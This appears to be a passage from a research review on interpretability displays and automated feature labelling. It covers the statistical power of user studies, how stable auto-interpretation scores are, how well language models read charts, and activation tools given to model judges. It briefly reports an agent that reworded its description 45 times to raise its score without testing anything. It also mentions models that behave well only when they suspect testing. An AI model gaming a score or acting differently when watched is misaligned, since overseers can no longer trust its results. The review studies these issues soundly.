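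Lincroft and colleagues give the limit as 2.20 questions. This agrees with the figure of 0.72 standard deviations, because the width of their confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 3.04 questions, and 0.72 × 3.04 ≈ 2.2. If the true difference were 1.2 questions, a study of this size would detect it only about a third of the time. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 100 people in each group.

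A non-significant result from a small study doesn't show that two tools are equally good. The same applies to Neural Transparency. With groups of 42 and 38, the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.63 standard deviations or larger, so it could have missed a modest effect of the chart on people's designs.

Studies can also detect small effects without recruiting more people. Perception experiments do this partly by collecting many judgements from each person, which makes each person's average more precise. When participants use every version of a display, researchers can also compare each person with themselves, so differences in ability matter less. This approach would suit short questions about a feature or a circuit, but not a 60-minute lesson.

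### How many studies changed only the visual design?

None of these studies gave people the same information in different visual forms and measured how well they used it.

| Study or tool | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues | Photographs and synthetic images for the same neurons |
| Colin and colleagues, neurons and learned features | Different units in the same layout |
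| ConceptViz | Nothing; everyone used one tool |
| Auditing game | Teams with different people, methods and access |
| SemanticLens | Explanations alone, then explanations with steering |
| ELIA | Three analyses, each with its own display |
| Neural Transparency | A chart of trait scores and no scores |
| PatchLens | Two tools that teach different material |

Borowski and colleagues came closest to testing presentation alone, because people did the same task for the same neurons, illustrated by either photographs or synthetic images. But the two kinds of image contain different information about a neuron, so the experiment varied the information people received as well as how it was presented.

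Researchers could easily run the missing experiment. They could show the 16 trait scores from Neural Transparency as a sunburst to some people and as bars to others, then ask which of two traits is stronger and by how much. They could also show a logit lens grid with arrows to one group and without them to another, and ask people to find the layer where the answer first appears. Because both groups would see the same data, any difference in accuracy would come from the drawing.

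## What changes when language models read the evidence first?

In most of the studies described so far, people read the evidence themselves, but on a working dashboard a language model has usually read it first. A large dictionary has too many features for people to describe by hand, so a model writes the descriptions and the dashboard shows them as labels. The person who opens the page then has to decide whether to believe the label, rather than work out a meaning from raw examples.

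### How software writes and scores a description

Automated interpretability usually has three steps:

1. Software collects passages that activate a feature.
2. A language model, the explainer, reads them and writes a description.
3. A second model, the scorer, uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other passages, and software compares the predictions with the real activations.

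In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) examine several scores of this kind. In detection, the scorer predicts which whole passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and classifies whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. In simulation, it predicts the activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.

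The explainer model reads text, so a dashboard's colours don't affect it, but someone still has to decide which tokens to mark. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels attribution graphs automatically. The system puts brackets around input tokens that score above a threshold, to show the explainer which ones mattered. Like a binary mask over an image, the brackets don't show which of the marked tokens scored highest.

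The explainer can also have too little evidence. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, the model described each feature from five passages that activated it and lists of the output words the feature promoted and suppressed. Like a dashboard's top examples, this evidence omits passages where the feature is inactive.

### Why expert descriptions scored worse

In 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared automatic descriptions with descriptions by interpretability researchers. They first checked how Delphi, a widely used labelling library from the research group EleutherAI, described 50 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B, and judged 19 of the descriptions inadequate. For example, Delphi described one feature as detecting "short substrings", when it was active on tokens ending in "u".

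They then built an agent that could write test passages, strengthen a feature to see its effect on the output, and revise its description. The human experts could run similar tests on Neuronpedia. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, scored the descriptions of 27 features from each source.

| Source of the description | Detection | Fuzzing | Features on which it scored best |
|---|---|---|---|
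| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 1 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 13 |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 13 |

The experts' detection score is only a little better than guessing, but Parkhamchuk and Payne doubt that the score measures quality. One expert wrote that a feature was active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". That description scored 59%, while Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%.

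Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts lost points for being thorough. A feature's top activations often look clean, but the weaker ones, which make up over 98% of the total, are much noisier. A description that covers them needs qualifications, and these seemed to confuse the scorer. The test passages can add to the problem. Van der Ben and colleagues used a version of detection in which all the active passages came from the top activations, so describing the weaker ones correctly could not raise the score.

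The scores also don't measure what a feature does to the output. An expert's description of one feature as anticipating words related to applications scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input text scored 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of features are better described by their output.

The agent learned little from its freedom to experiment. On one feature it reworded its description 45 times in a row to gain 2%, without running another test. A simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and Delphi.

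These are good reasons to distrust the score, but they don't prove that the experts' descriptions were better. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged quality by their own criteria, which the experts had been trying to meet, and a stronger scorer might have handled the qualifications. They also suggest that the automatic methods are near a limit set by the features themselves, many of which can't be summed up in one sentence. The script's success suggests that the methods could still improve somewhat. A fairer test would ask people to predict activations at every level, including zero, from each description.

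### The same feature can get very different scores

Even a score that measured the right thing would be of little use if it changed every time someone ran the software. Van der Ben and colleagues tested this on dictionaries for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 250 features in each experiment. They changed one part of the process at a time and calculated

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

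A value of 1 means each feature always gets the same score. Near 0, the differences between features are mostly noise, and estimates can be slightly negative. The table gives the values for Pythia first, then Apertus.

| What changed | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.03, 0.16 |
| Random draw of activating examples | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.02, −0.05 |
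| Model that wrote the description | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.57, 0.44 |
| Wording of the description | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.86, 0.93 |

Detection was the most stable score overall, but it still depended heavily on which examples the software drew. The top ten features by detection score on one draw overlapped with those on another about as much as expected by chance. Average scores hide this variation. On Pythia, mean detection stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text while individual features' scores rose and fell.

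Choices about the process accounted for more of the variance than the type of sparse autoencoder did, on every score and both models. The autoencoder type's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the source of the text accounted for 50%. A finding that one type of autoencoder is more interpretable than another may therefore reflect the study's settings. Some variation between texts is legitimate, since a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia, but scores were also unstable between two general collections of web text.

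A dashboard that prints a single score makes it look far more exact than this. Averaging several draws would help. If one draw has reliability r, the average of k draws has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Van der Ben and colleagues consider a value of 0.75 good. Reaching that value for detection would take 14 draws at the Pythia value of 0.178 and 40 at the Apertus value of 0.071.

### Checking a label against its tests

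If the software keeps a record of how it tested the label, a reviewer can examine those tests instead of relying on the score. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that writes 12 passages that should activate a feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then revises its description of the feature based on the results. The second set supplies the cases that people following a positive test strategy tend to leave out. In one example, the agent first described a feature as knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, then revised the description because informal French mattered more.

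A revised description ranked first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model. This headline result is less impressive than it looks because up to four revisions competed with each original. With four revisions, one of them would rank first 80% of the time even if all five descriptions were equally good.

The agent's log is more useful to a reviewer than its win rate because it records each hypothesis with the passages and activations used to test it. A reviewer who sees that the label "bridges" failed on three passages about footbridges can judge it without reading dozens of top examples. But the reviewer sees the label first, and may interpret the passages in its favour.

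### Attribution graphs that arrive already labelled

Grouping the features of an attribution graph into supernodes by hand can take one to two hours. The pipeline in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* uses a language model to sort the features into named groups based on the feature descriptions. This costs about five cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features.

The researchers tested the pipeline on 100 questions that need an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas, where the model first has to identify Texas. The pipeline found a group for the intermediate step in 97 cases. In two others it missed relevant features, and in the last the pruned graph contained none. Strengthening these groups made the correct answer more likely and suppressing them made it less likely, so the labels had support beyond sounding plausible.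 But the researchers knew what to look for, and on arithmetic the labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

Automatic groups of features were compared with groups that people had made when annotating 15 graphs. A model read each group's description and picked out passages that activate the group's features. It was right 81.7% of the time with automatic groups of similar size and 81.8% of the time with human ones. When the model instead had to pick out a group's member from the member's written description, it did better with the automatic groups (80.8% against 66.6%), but this test favours them because a model formed them by reading such descriptions.

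ADAG records which input tokens drive each feature and which output words the feature raises or lowers, then groups features that are similar in both respects. This makes supernodes less likely to hide opposing effects. With 16 groups, only 0.1% of feature pairs within a group pushed every output word in opposite directions, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method. A person still has to choose the number of groups.

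Arora and colleagues compared human labels with ADAG's automatic ones for eight groups in the state-capitals task, scoring the labels by how well a model could use them to predict each group's behaviour. The average correlations were almost equal for inputs (0.779 for human labels and 0.774 for ADAG's), but ADAG's labels did better for outputs (0.812, compared with 0.648 for human labels). ADAG keeps the highest-scoring of several candidate descriptions, which probably gives it an advantage.

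### Can models read the charts themselves?

Models that accept images could also read the displays, or stand in for people when a designer tests a display. Early results were poor. *Toward a Machine Bertin* (Keith-Norambuena, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 scored at the 16th percentile of people on a chart-reading test. Such results go out of date quickly, as the title *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting* (2025) indicates.

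*LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (Seto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated three newer models on a 53-question version of the same test with new charts. Claude Opus 4.5 got 80% right, GPT-5.2 Pro 91% and Gemini 3 Flash 94%. They beat the public's published accuracy on 40, 47 and 47 of the questions, although the public had seen different charts. All three were poor at spotting misleading elements in a chart. Adding one worked example to the prompt cut Claude's accuracy to 57%.

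On simpler judgements like Cleveland and McGill's, models don't seem to share the human ranking. In *How Do Artificial Agents Make Decisions in Light of Visual Data?* (2026), models estimated proportions with almost no error from pie charts but were off by an average of about 8 percentage points with bars. People usually do better with bars, but the task may have suited pies because a slice directly shows a proportion of a whole. *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (2026) asked models to rank angles and sizes. Claude Opus 4.7 ordered 96.8% of pairs correctly by size and 88.5% by angle, while the weakest model on angles scored 59.7%. By contrast, Cleveland and McGill's participants judged angle more accurately than area, though they estimated ratios instead of ranking.

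A model that reads charts accurately can still be a poor substitute for a human viewer, because a designer needs to know which mistakes people will make. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, measured whether models fail on the same images as people:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If a person and a model each recognize 80% of images, by chance they should both be right or both be wrong on 68% of them (0.8² + 0.2²). If they agree on 84%, κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.5. Of 45 models that identified objects from silhouettes, 34 were more accurate than people, but only four of the 34 matched people's mistakes as closely as people match one another's. Models that did well on one grouping task were often unremarkable on another, so a designer would have to check a model on the task it will be used for.

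Charts may help models too. In *Does visualization help AI understand data?*, Li, Sun and Wattenberg (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 lists of points and asked them to describe any patterns. With four or five clusters, adding a scatterplot made GPT-4.1 at least 2.3 times as accurate and Claude at least 1.7 times. The models did worst when the researchers attached the wrong scatterplot, and they mentioned the mismatch in only 7 of 800 trials. Both models are now old, and neither could run code, which would let a model count clusters without a picture.

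### Do activation readings help a model explain behaviour?

Language models can also use interpretability tools to investigate another model. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the tools help. The researchers first collected odd behaviours from ordinary prompts. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30.

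Claude Opus 4.8 then read the original conversation and judged whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was 15 points or less. In some conditions, Claude could also use one of three tools up to five times. One answers questions about activations, another describes them in sentences, and the third lists active sparse autoencoder features with their labels.

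The judge did no better with any of the tools than when it read the conversation alone. This was true with both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, and after another model had optimized the prompts and settings overnight. The tools improved some answers but misled the judge on others. Their output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but seldom connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the sentence-writing tool explicitly stated the cause only 0.6% of the time.

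The judge received text, so a misread shade or crossed line can't explain the failure. A clearer display would not add a causal link missing from the output. The test is limited because anyone able to run the model could try the edit, and because Karvonen and colleagues did not let the judge use tools that change activations. In a companion post, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, they say that such tools may be more useful when no clean experiment is possible, for example when trying to find out whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested. They also recommend separating what a tool revealed from what the transcript already showed, which would let a reviewer see how much the tool added.

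### What people still have to read

One position is that perception research now matters less to interpretability, because its findings are about human vision, as Keith-Norambuena stresses, while the models that label features receive numbers and text. People would no longer have to compare shades of colour to read the evidence. Cost also favours the models. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, so a dictionary of 16,384 features would cost about $6,400 to $28,000.

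The opposing view is that people still review the cases on which decisions depend, and that each case they review now matters more. The annotation pipeline labelled 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences, and a second model selected ten for people to read. The readers found two interesting. In one, features related to rivers were active before the model being studied had produced any text about water, apparently because it was planning to name a river.

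The first position is right about most of the reading. But the filter determines which graphs people see, and nobody reported checking the 990 it rejected. Even if reviewers read 30 of those at random and found nothing interesting, as many as 9.5% of the rejected graphs could still be interesting, at 95% confidence. Choosing features for review by their scores would be no safer, because the ranking changes so much when new examples are drawn.

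The second position is stronger for some displays than for others. A reviewer checking labels has less need to judge the exact shade of a token, and more need to compare predicted with actual activations or to see whether two scores differ by more than their variation between draws. Bars, dots and intervals on a common scale can show both comparisons, and there is much better evidence about how people read them than about how people read highlighted text.
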